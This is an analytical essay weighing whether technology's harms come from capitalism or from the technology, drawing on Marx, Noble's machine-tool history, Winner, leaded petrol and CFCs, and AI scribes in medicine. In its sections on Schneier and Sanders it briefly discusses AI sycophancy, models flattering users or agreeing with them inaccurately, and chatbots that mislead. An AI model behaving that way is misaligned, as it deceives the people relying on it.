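# Capitalism or technology: where technology's harms come from, and how incentives shape what gets invented

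## What does it mean to blame capitalism or technology for a harm?

Modern technologies bring benefits, but also harms such as lost jobs, polluted air, apps that people struggle to put down, and chatbots that mislead. For-profit companies build most of these products, and people have long disputed how much of the harm comes from the technology and how much from the economic system. Critics of capitalism mostly blame the system. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, for example, argued in 2021 that fears of technology are mostly fears of how capitalism will use it. Their opponents answer that some harms come with a technology no matter who owns it, and that governments have caused the same harms without a profit motive.

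In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could free the doctor to spend longer with each patient, listen more closely and explain more. Or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. They argue that the outcome depends on market incentives and has nothing to do with the technology.

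Their conclusion is right in the sense that the software is the same in both practices, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the practice with one overloaded doctor also depends on the software, because without it nobody could handle five doctors' patient lists. Whether capitalism is to blame for that practice depends on what "to blame" and "capitalism" mean.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capitalism "among the most ill-defined" keywords in the social sciences and humanities. A workable definition is an economy in which private owners hold most of the productive assets and invest where they expect profit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people are free to sell their labour, markets play a major role in allocating resources, and firms produce to make money and only secondarily to meet needs.

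A market incentive is much narrower than capitalism. It is the gain or loss a firm can expect from a choice, given its prices, customers and investors. Incentives can change while ownership stays the same. A private American clinic may earn a fee for every visit or a fixed sum for every registered patient, and it operates in a capitalist economy either way. If hurried appointments became rarer after a switch from fees to fixed sums, that would be evidence that the fees were to blame, but only weak evidence that private ownership was.

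Economists have a narrower vocabulary for what goes wrong in markets. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Helbling's *What Are Externalities?* (2010) gives the standard example of a polluter who counts the direct costs of production but not the neighbours' medical bills, and so produces too much. Research is the standard example in the other direction. Firms do too little of it because they cannot collect everything that others gain from it. Both are market failures, in which choices that benefit private parties leave society worse off than an available alternative would. CORE Econ's *Air pollution* draws the usual lesson that public policy may improve matters when prices leave out such effects.

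Not every harm is a market failure. If the overloaded doctor misses a diagnosis, and the patient and a hospital elsewhere bear the consequences, that is an externality. But if the remaining doctor gave equally good care for less money, an economist could call the change efficient, even though the four dismissed doctors would still be out of work. Much of the anger at capitalism is about who gains and who loses, and showing that there was no market failure doesn't address that.

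The debate also relies on a distinction between a technology's capability, meaning what it can do in anyone's hands, and its deployment, meaning who uses it, for what purpose and on what terms. In the doctor's case the capability is constant and the deployment varies. Schneier and Sanders sort complaints about AI along similar lines. They class mixed-up facts and gullibility as technological problems, and the division of energy costs and of AI's benefits as an incentive problem. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when that is inaccurate or bad for them, is harder to classify. They list it as technological but also say that developers choose to train models that please users.

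The other distinction is between seeking profit and competing. *What Is Capitalism?*, Jahan and Mahmud's explainer for the International Monetary Fund, lists self-interest and competition as separate pillars of the system, and either can exist without the other. A monopolist seeks profit without rivals, while university laboratories race to publish and states compete for prestige and military advantage. Schneier and Sanders themselves describe the Chinese government encouraging lean, freely available AI models, perhaps partly for national influence. If a harm comes from cutting corners to be first, removing the profit may not end the race or the harm.

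### Three different claims

Somebody who blames capitalism for a harm may be making a claim about cause, about share or about remedy.

The claim about cause is that the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the profit motive. This claim is the easiest to establish and the least exclusive. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a disease as an earlier condition without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, with other conditions held fixed. Flicking a switch causes a light to come on, and so do the wiring, the power supply and the working bulb. By that definition, capitalism and technology can both be causes of the same harm, and proving that one is a cause does not rule out the other.

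The claim about share is that capitalism accounts for most of the harm. Schneier and Sanders make this sort of claim when they call gaps in political and economic systems "the primary influence" on how companies develop and use AI. Supporting such a claim requires some way to measure capitalism's share of the harm.

The claim about remedy is that the best way to intervene is to change the economic rules. This doesn't follow from the other two claims and needs its own argument, because it depends on what each intervention would cost and who could carry it out. Rothman and Greenland mention phenylketonuria, a disorder that many people regard as purely genetic. Doctors prevent the intellectual disability it can cause by changing the patient's diet, not the patient's genes. Similarly, a critic could be right that the profit motive lies behind a dangerous product, while the cheapest remedy is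 to ban the product. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, locate the trouble in the economic system and look for the remedy there too. They reject pauses in AI research and call for taxes, antitrust enforcement and wider corporate duties.

### Why the shares do not add up

A small table of invented numbers shows the difficulty with shares. The numbers represent harm to a medical practice's patients, in arbitrary units.

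| | No pressure to raise patient numbers | Pressure to raise patient numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI assistant** | 0 | 1 |
| **AI assistant** | 2 | 10 |

With neither factor, there is no harm. The assistant alone causes 2 units of harm, perhaps because errors slip into the notes. Pressure alone causes 1, because a doctor who types every note can only hurry so much. Together they cause 10.

Removing the pressure but keeping the assistant cuts the harm from 10 units to 2, so the incentive is responsible for 80 per cent of it. Removing the assistant but keeping the pressure cuts the harm from 10 units to 1, so the technology is responsible for 90 per cent. These shares add up to 170 per cent because both include the 7 units that occur only when the incentive and the technology are present together. Removing either one prevents those 7. Of the other 3 units, 2 need only the technology and 1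 needs only the incentive.

Epidemiologists have known for decades that a single case of disease can have several causes, so the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 per cent, with no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 75 per cent of the cases and drinking for 67 per cent. They also describe a dispute from the 1970s, when US government scientists attributed as much as 40 per cent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancers. This reasoning was wrong, because exposures at work could have contributed to the same cases. Both sides of the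 argument about capitalism are prone to a similar mistake. If flawed training methods contribute to half of a chatbot's bad answers, the market's share can still be more than half.

The shares can be made to add up. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* covers "sequential" and "average" versions of the calculation. The sequential version removes the factors in turn and attributes to each the drop that follows. For the medical practice, removing the incentive first attributes 8 units to it and 2 to the technology. Removing the technology first attributes 9 units to it and 1 to the incentive. The incentive's share is 80 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on which factor the analyst removes first. Averaging the two orders gives 45 per cent for the incentive and 55 per cent for the technology, but these figures do not match the result of any action anybody could take. So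 when causes interact, "what is the primary source of this harm?" has no single numerical answer.

The answer also depends on which cases one compares. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example about yellow shanks, a trait that some fowl develop if they carry certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes it to diet. Both have observed correctly. Likewise, a researcher who compares different products within one country will tend to find that technology explains the differences in harm, while one who compares a single product across countries will tend to find that institutions do. Jahan and Mahmud observe that some form of capitalism underlies nearly all economies today. A factor present almost everywhere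 explains little of the difference between cases, however much it contributes to the harm, just as the second farmer overlooks the genes because every bird in the flock carries them.

The numbers alone are also not enough to choose a remedy. Scrapping the assistant avoids one more unit of harm than removing the pressure, but it also loses whatever time the assistant saved. Different people control the two options. A practice manager can cancel a software contract but cannot rewrite national payment rules, and a legislature is in roughly the opposite position. Something also has to replace the old incentive, and the "no pressure" column doesn't specify what. Salaried doctors with capped lists might bring the harm down to 2, while a public service with a waiting-list target might not.

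The table also doesn't show how the causes produce the harm. Pearce and Greenland (2023) point out in *On causal and preventive interdependence* that figures can establish that some lung cancers need both smoking and asbestos exposure without showing how the two combine. The 7 joint units in the medical practice might arise because managers lengthen the patient list once the assistant arrives, or because hurried doctors stop checking its drafts. A cap on patient numbers would deal with the first, and a rule that doctors must review every note would partly deal with the second.

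### Varying one factor at a time

We can still answer two more modest questions: whether the harm changes when the incentive changes but the technology stays the same, and whether it changes when the technology changes but the incentive stays the same. If the harm persists under a quite different incentive, the profit motive was not necessary for it. If it nearly disappears, the incentive was necessary, though other factors may have been too.

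The example of the doctor's assistant can be tested, because similar software already exists. An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. Two American studies come close to varying the technology while holding incentives fixed, because they compare clinicians who adopted a scribe with colleagues at the same institutions who did not. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covers five academic health systems with 1,809 adopters. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and with 0.49 extra visits a week. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers one of those systems, the University of California, San Francisco, and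 reports 0.80 extra visits a week and somewhat higher billing, though the hospital had set no new productivity requirement. Most of these clinicians chose to adopt the tool, so they may differ from those who declined, but an extra visit every week or two is far less than five times the patients.

Varying the incentive is harder. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, consider the same kind of scribe software under two American ways of paying for care. Under fee-for-service, fuller notes justify billing a visit at a higher level, and the money goes to the clinic. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers receive a sum for each member that rises with the member's recorded illnesses, so fuller notes yield more diagnoses and the money goes first to the insurer. The same software thus creates different temptations for clinics and insurers. This is reasoning about incentives, and the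 brief contains no measured comparison of the two systems.

Comparing countries varies the incentive more thoroughly, but it also varies other conditions. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians at a Singapore medical centre. With the scribe, the share of the consultation spent in eye contact rose from about 70 to 77 per cent, and the total time per patient did not change significantly. This is the kinder of the two outcomes Schneier and Sanders describe. In England's tax-funded health service, both outcomes occurred together. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits* (2025) covers more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, where direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5 per cent while appointments became 8.2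 per cent shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4 per cent more patients per shift. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) promotes the tools as a way both to give each patient more attention and to free time to see others.

So managers do not need a profit motive to fill saved time with more patients. A fixed budget and a queue are enough, and the people in the queue benefit. The comparison is loose, though, because the scribes, specialties and staffing differed between countries. None of these studies tested the case that worries Schneier and Sanders, in which managers dismiss the other four doctors.

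Holding the technology fixed ignores that incentives helped to shape it, as they acknowledge when they write that "Capitalism steers technology, and technology steers markets". Dai and colleagues note that one vendor, Ambience Healthcare, now advertises that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance", whereas earlier marketing in the field emphasized saving doctors time. If hospitals had earned more from short notes, vendors would have had reason to build a different product. A comparison over a few months can detect only how people use the tool they already have, so it would have to run long enough for someone to build a different tool to detect the incentive's full effect.

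## Why do critics say the fault lies with capitalism?

Since the early factories, critics have blamed capitalism rather than technology for the harms of power looms, machine tools, search engines and AI. They disagree about what capitalism does wrong. Karl Marx accused factory owners of putting good machines to bad use. The historian David Noble went further and blamed managers for their choice of which machines to develop.

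### Marx on machines and their owners

In the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx answers economists who held that a machine which displaces workers also frees enough capital to employ them again. He imagines a carpet manufacturer who spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on the wages of 100 men. The manufacturer dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 on machinery, which leaves nothing to rehire them with. The country has as much food as before, and its carpets are cheaper, but the 50 men go without food because their wages were their only means of buying it.

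From cases like this Marx builds a general argument:

1. A machine in itself shortens the time a job takes, lightens the work and adds to society's wealth.
2. In a factory run for profit, the same machine lengthens the working day, speeds up the work and impoverishes the workers.
3. So the harm comes from the capitalist use of machinery and not from machinery as such.

The owner's aim explains the second premise. Marx says at the start of the chapter that capitalists use machinery to make goods cheaper and to lengthen the part of the day when the worker works for them unpaid.

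Marx's opponents accepted the distinction between the machine and its use, but concluded that the harms were therefore unreal, and that anyone who attacked the capitalist use of machines must want to abolish machines. Marx compares them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*. He imagines Sikes blaming the knife for a cut throat and asking the jury whether they would do without knives in farming and surgery.

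Marx had plenty of evidence for his second premise. His first was harder to support because capitalists owned nearly every large factory he could observe. He complained that his opponents could not imagine machinery under any other ownership. They may have lacked imagination, but it was also fair to ask for an example of such ownership.

In an interview, *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (Hendrix, 2025), Jathan Sadowski, a technology scholar at Monash University in Australia, discusses the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He says that different owners sometimes kept the same kind of loom side by side in one factory, and that the Luddites broke only the looms of owners notorious for low pay and dangerous work. Because the looms were the same, they can't explain why some owners treated workers worse than others did. Capitalism can't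 explain it either, because all the owners were capitalists. Sadowski's other example is better evidence for Marx. By his account, workers had used the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine, for more than a century before they turned on it, so something other than the machine must have changed.

### Chiang and Hinton on AI

Chiang's 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's scenario of a strawberry-picking AI that wipes out humanity to maximise its output. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* quotes the main steps of the argument that follows. Chiang argues that the imagined AI is dangerous because it pursues one goal and ignores everything else, and that technology companies already pursue market share in this way because capitalism rewards them for it. Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists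 have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", and that the catastrophe they fear from AI reflects their own conduct.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance proves nothing about AI, just as comparing the Pentagon's budget to a black hole doesn't settle whether black holes exist. He added that capitalism is only one of several processes that pursue a single target, since evolution selects for reproduction and politics selects for winning elections. His first point shows that the resemblance is no evidence that AI is safe, but it doesn't answer Chiang's complaint about companies. The second is a bigger problem for Chiang, because it implies that putting elected politicians in charge of a technology would replace one narrow target with another.

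In a 2021 interview, Chiang asked Ezra Klein to imagine the whole world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care, perhaps free college and a basic income. He said people would worry much less about new technology, though not every technology would be benign. So most of the worry must come from what American companies can do to people without a safety net.

Chiang's thought experiment is persuasive about safety nets, but Denmark is itself a capitalist country. The experiment changes what happens to people who lose out and leaves the profit motive in place. It is therefore an argument against what he calls the mode of capitalism that the United States practises, not against capitalism in general.

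The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, applied the argument to jobs. He told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that rich people will use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*). "That's not AI's fault," he said, "that is the capitalist system." His reasoning is close to Marx's about the carpet factory. AI makes it possible to do without workers, but the owners decide whether to do so and keep the savings.

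Hinton made an exception for health care, however. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price, because patients always want more. American health care has private firms and profits too, so if Hinton is right, unemployment depends on how much more of a service people want as well as on who owns the machines. He also does not blame capitalism for every danger. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence is developed at 10 to 20 per cent, and he treats that as a risk from the technology itself.

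### Noble's machine tools

Marx, Chiang and Hinton all take the technology as given and object to what owners do with it. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) argues that the owners' interests shape the technology itself. He examines the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Traditionally, a skilled machinist guided the cutting with levers and cranks, and so had a good deal of control over its pace.

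Engineers found two ways of automating these tools after the Second World War. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric, the smaller company Gisholt and a few others developed record-playback. A machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape made the machine repeat them. The other method was numerical control. Programmers described the part mathematically and converted the description into coded instructions on a tape, so the instructions came from an office instead of from the machinist. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

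Numerical control became the standard, and hardly any factory ever used record-playback. Noble's explanation runs as follows:

1. Both methods worked, and record-playback was simple enough for small workshops to use without programmers or computers.
2. Record-playback left control of the work with machinists, and numerical control promised to move it to managers.
3. The managers and engineers who made the choice wanted that change, and the savings from numerical control were doubtful.
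4. So numerical control won in part because it suited the people who had the power to choose.

Noble's evidence for the third premise comes from people who were there. One observer at a record-playback demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems at General Electric told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management", and asked why managers shouldn't have it. General Electric had gone through the biggest strike in its history in 1946, led by machinists, and kept its automation project secret. For the second premise, Noble cites a 1968 study of British factories by Erik Christensen, who found that machinists kept both their pay scale and their control of the work only where firms used record-playback or a similar system.

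Noble concedes there were also technical and financial reasons. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not make. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and on the fixtures that hold the metal in place. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959, and from 1955 it bought more than 100 of the machines for its contractors' factories. Noble says he emphasises control because other accounts leave it out. That is a good reason to write the essay, but it doesn't establish that control mattered most.

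The managers did not get everything they wanted, either. Operators turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Firms that put unskilled people on the new machines soon reversed the decision, because they needed skilled operators to notice errors in the programs and wear on the tools.

### What historians have objected

Noble expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial article in *Technology and Culture*, describes the book's polarised reception. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic. The labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, thought Noble's dogmatism did the thesis a disservice and that he had neglected the gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that the book neglected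 chronology and economic explanations.

Adler's *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990) makes the most damaging criticism. Adler argues that it is very easy to show that capitalists had some influence on a machine's design, but exceedingly difficult to show that their wish for control was the dominant influence. Noble documents that wish but does not show that it outweighed the machines' performance. Adler doubts that Marx would have agreed with Noble, because he reads Marx as believing that competition speeds up mechanisation while science and engineering mostly set its direction. He also questions how general the harm was. In a 1967 American survey, 170 workers had stayed in the same job while their machines changed. Of these, 53 per cent said the job now needed more skill and 7 per cent said it needed less. The sample is small, and workers whose jobs had lost their skill were probably less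 likely to have stayed.

Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, a doctoral thesis on British automation, calls Noble's analysis biased and argues that record-playback, the rejected design, was worse than he allowed. It reproduced a machinist's mistakes along with the machinist's skill, which mattered for parts such as turbine blades. Noble argued that machinists could correct errors while recording, and that the method was as accurate as numerical control, to a thousandth of an inch. Hamilton also found a different motive for numerical control in Britain, where the electronics firm Ferranti began its project in 1952 because a local shortage of skilled machinists was holding up its radar parts. Noble was suspicious of such shortages and asked why firms that complained of them had cut their apprenticeships.

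In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool business in Michigan, wrote that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen it succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that plants with more than 100 employees held 60 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in 1983, but that the small workshops' share was growing, so Kuttner's experience might become more typical. Numerical control, which managers chose partly to weaken machinists, could evidently serve machinists well in a different kind of firm.

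### One business model or the whole system?

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, makes a similar argument about the internet in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Google at first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, with investors demanding revenue, it began to use the leftover data to predict which advertisements people would click, and sold advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Other companies copied the method. Influencing people's behaviour makes it easier to predict, so competition pushes companies from observing people towards steering them. Zuboff concludes that digital technology did not require any of this, and that the fault lies with a new and predatory form of capitalism.

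The critic Evgeny Morozov replied to Shoshana Zuboff in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), an essay for *The Baffler*, that she was blaming one business model for what capitalism does in general. Companies collect data because it helps them profit and beat rivals, and they will use other methods when those work better. A company that lived on subscriptions could still crush its competitors and exploit its workers, and Zuboff's theory would give people little reason to object.

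If Zuboff is right, replacing targeted advertising with another source of revenue should remove much of the harm, but if Morozov is right, much of it should return in another form. Morozov's claim is harder to test, because almost every large internet company operates in a capitalist economy or sells to one.

### What would another system have chosen?

These critics all argue, some more convincingly than others, that someone seeking profit chose a harmful option when others were available. It doesn't follow that a public agency or a workers' cooperative would have chosen better.

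Noble's own evidence complicates the case against capitalism, because a government buyer made numerical control possible. Only one company had invested its own money in the machines before the Air Force created a market for them. Machine builders normally have to consider what a customer can afford, but here they had little reason to, because the Air Force was paying. A defender of markets could use the same history to argue that record-playback would have had a better chance if firms had been spending their own money.

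Noble does compare two systems, using a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two had similar machines, similar products and about as many employees. At Lynn, managers did not let operators edit the programs on the newer computer-controlled machines. At Kongsberg, operators routinely did all the editing, and a programmer there told Noble that "the operator knows best". So the machines did not make the restriction at Lynn necessary.

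It is less clear that private ownership did. Noble credits the Norwegian result mainly to a powerful union, which had hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems and appointed a shop steward to scrutinise them. He calls the arrangement unusual even for Norway. The union had to be vigilant because the systems managers proposed always included ways of monitoring workers. If managers in a state-owned factory also wanted to monitor workers, the profit motive can't be the only reason managers want control.

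Schneier and Sanders argue that AI doesn't require developers to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale or to run them on every web search, so its energy use reflects corporate decisions made under market incentives. They contrast this with Chinese developers, who work in a different political and economic system and give away smaller, cheaper models, and with Swiss public institutions, which built a model called Apertus using licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower.

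These examples show that other choices are possible, but they are weak evidence about capitalism. China's developers include large technology companies, and American restrictions on advanced chips would give them a reason to economize under any economic system. Schneier and Sanders do not compare Apertus's capabilities with those of the expensive commercial models, so some of the saving may come from building a less capable model.

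Schneier and Sanders's division of AI's problems into technical and economic ones is also unstable. They call sycophancy and overconfident answers technical problems but trace both to developers' choices. They also say that AI systems have become better at using the web and staying within their guardrails because OpenAI and Anthropic made those problems a priority. By that account, incentives help determine which technical problems get solved, and a problem can remain classed as technical for years because nobody profits from fixing it. Classifying sycophancy properly would require knowing whether developers could remove it if they wanted to, which Schneier and Sanders don't say.

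## Which harms come with a technology whoever owns it?

Marx blamed the owners of machines, but he also wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Read literally, this line expresses technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines its social effects. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), considers the line misleading as a summary of Marx, whose long chapter on machinery supports the opposite view. If determinism is right, many harms would remain even if ownership or incentives changed, and critics who blame capitalism for those harms are mistaken.

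### Determinism and its critics

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took an extreme position in *The Technological Society* (1954), writing that "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did." He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including office procedures and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul argued that once people judge methods by efficiency, nobody really chooses between them. A firm or a state that declines the most efficient method loses to a rival that adopts it, and each new method causes problems that people solve with further methods. In his view, capitalist firms and socialist ministries behave alike in this respect.

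Ellul's argument is weakest in its use of the word "efficient". A method may look efficient only because its owner ignores externalities such as pollution, and another method might win if the owner had to pay for them. Ellul is more convincing about rivalry, since an army that refuses a better rifle loses even though it isn't seeking profit.

The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder determinism, in two parts, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). The first is that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, so a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that scientists can predict its general course. He thought the order came from limits on what people know and what they can make. Hero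 of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but steam engines could not be produced industrially until metalworkers could cast large, accurate iron cylinders.

A steam-mill needs workers who come to one site and keep to a strict timetable, and managers to supervise them, whoever owns the mill. Heilbroner observed that the Soviet Union called itself socialist although its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. He could not tell whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but he was sure it would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat".

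He admitted that his evidence fell well short of proof. He also quoted a warning about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, when Japanese offices employed women and had hardly any typewriters. He ended by limiting determinism to a period of "high capitalism and low socialism", when technical change has outrun the institutions that could guide it. This concedes a lot to critics of capitalism, because it implies that technology looks independent partly because governments leave its direction to the market.

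The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued against the idea that technical merit decides which design wins. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) uses the bicycle as its example. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because riding it took nerve, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that different social groups see different machines in the same object. John Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and were won over only when the tyre proved faster. The argument then ended, a stage Pinch and Bijker call closure, because the tyre had solved the problem of speed rather than vibration. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman conclude more generally that several designs are usually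 possible, so the one that prevails could have been different.

Evidence that a machine could have been designed differently is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machines we have are the only ones we could have had, but a weaker reply to the claim that some harms come with a technology. Riders can fall off every bicycle ever sold, and a car of any design can kill a pedestrian at motorway speed. The dispute over capitalism therefore depends less on whether a design could have been different than on whether every workable design would have caused the harm.

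### Winner's two claims

The political theorist Langdon Winner drew a similar distinction in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), between two claims that readers often confuse. The first is that a particular design can settle a dispute within a community, and the second is that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power.

Winner's famous example of the first is a set of about 200 low overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks, supposedly had them built too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who were less likely to own cars, could not reach Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974).

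Joerges (1999) argues in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is wrong. Caro's evidence for a deliberate design came from two interviews, at least one of them almost half a century after the event. American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks, so Moses was following the usual rule. A railway and ordinary roads also crossed Long Island, so the parkways were not the only way to the coast. But Caro did have an answer to the point about the rule, since the engineer he interviewed recalled Moses reasoning that later politicians could change a law more easily than a bridge.

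The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges and found an average clearance of 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway, against 2.94 to 3.13 metres on three comparable parkways nearby, according to *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017). Campanella concluded that the engineer was probably right. Moses's bridges were unusually low, but the measurements don't establish why he built them that way, and Campanella also found that Moses provided for buses at another of his beaches.

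Even if Caro was right, the bridges aren't evidence that the harm came with the technology, because another builder could have built them higher. They also aren't evidence that the profit motive caused the harm, because Moses was a public official. Winner's first claim is about the people who choose designs, and it applies to the managers Noble describes as well as to Moses.

Only the second claim, that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, bears on ownership. Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb. Any state that has one needs a rigid chain of command to keep it from being stolen or set off without authority, and the Soviet Union needed this as much as the United States did. In a weaker version of the claim, a technology suits an arrangement without requiring it, as solar panels suit small local owners.

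The implications of the strong version depend on how much of society the required arrangement covers. Elected governments in Britain, France and India control nuclear weapons, so a strict hierarchy inside the armed forces can exist within a democracy. Winner recognized this distinction and urged democracies to keep the bomb's chain of command from spreading to the rest of political life.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

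Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, worked on two products that help distinguish harms that companies tolerate from harms that nobody foresees. In 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a damaging form of uncontrolled combustion. In 1928 he led the small team that developed the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant.

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that it would be a serious menace to public health, and the Surgeon General wrote to ask about the danger. Midgley replied that his colleagues had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. Early in 1923 he stopped work for several weeks to recover from lead poisoning. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio that February. In October 1924 five workers died after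 exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill.

General Motors also had an alternative in alcohol, which Midgley had shown prevented knocking. But the company could patent the use of tetraethyl lead and not the use of alcohol. Lead had a technical advantage too, because a few grams treated a gallon of petrol, while alcohol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel.

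In the 1920s, nobody had established how much harm the low doses of lead in exhaust fumes would do to the public. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban in 1926 and recommended further studies, but the government did not carry them out. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research. The companies knew lead was dangerous but not how dangerous these doses were, and they had little reason to find out. That is a fairly strong case against the profit motive, although the government shares the blame. Algeria, where a state-owned company refined leaded petrol, was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021.

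CFCs looked safer than earlier refrigerants. Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the new gas in front of an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle, to show, correctly, that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

The damage happened in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1928 chemists had not yet worked out how the ozone layer formed, let alone what chlorine did to it. James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs across the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the warning that proved correct, about 46 years after the invention and 30 years after Midgley's death.

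A state-owned refrigerator factory with the same knowledge would also have had good reason to choose CFCs. University scientists with no stake in refrigerators didn't suspect the damage either, which weakens the objection that nobody looked for it because nobody stood to profit from finding it. The profit motive matters more after scientists identified the danger in 1974, and from then on the case is much like that of leaded petrol. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence for years and agreed to stop making CFCs only in 1988.

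### Capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands

Lead and CFCs caused harm as side effects, but other technologies are dangerous because of what they let people do on purpose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

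Nick Bostrom's main example is nuclear fission. Building a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In a population of millions, a few people would have wanted to destroy a city, and no police force could have stopped them all. Cities would have been at risk under any economic system. His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a capability like this, and that it will devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at preventive policing and global cooperation.

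Bostrom does not claim to have proved this. His urn is also a poor model in one way, because people invent defences, such as vaccines, that can make a dangerous technology less harmful. He concedes that the policing he describes could make tyranny easier. One of his types of vulnerability is an ordinary externality on a huge scale, in which many people each gain a little from an action that is ruinous when everyone does it. Changing incentives could prevent that type, but would do little to stop someone from making a weapon out of glass and metal.

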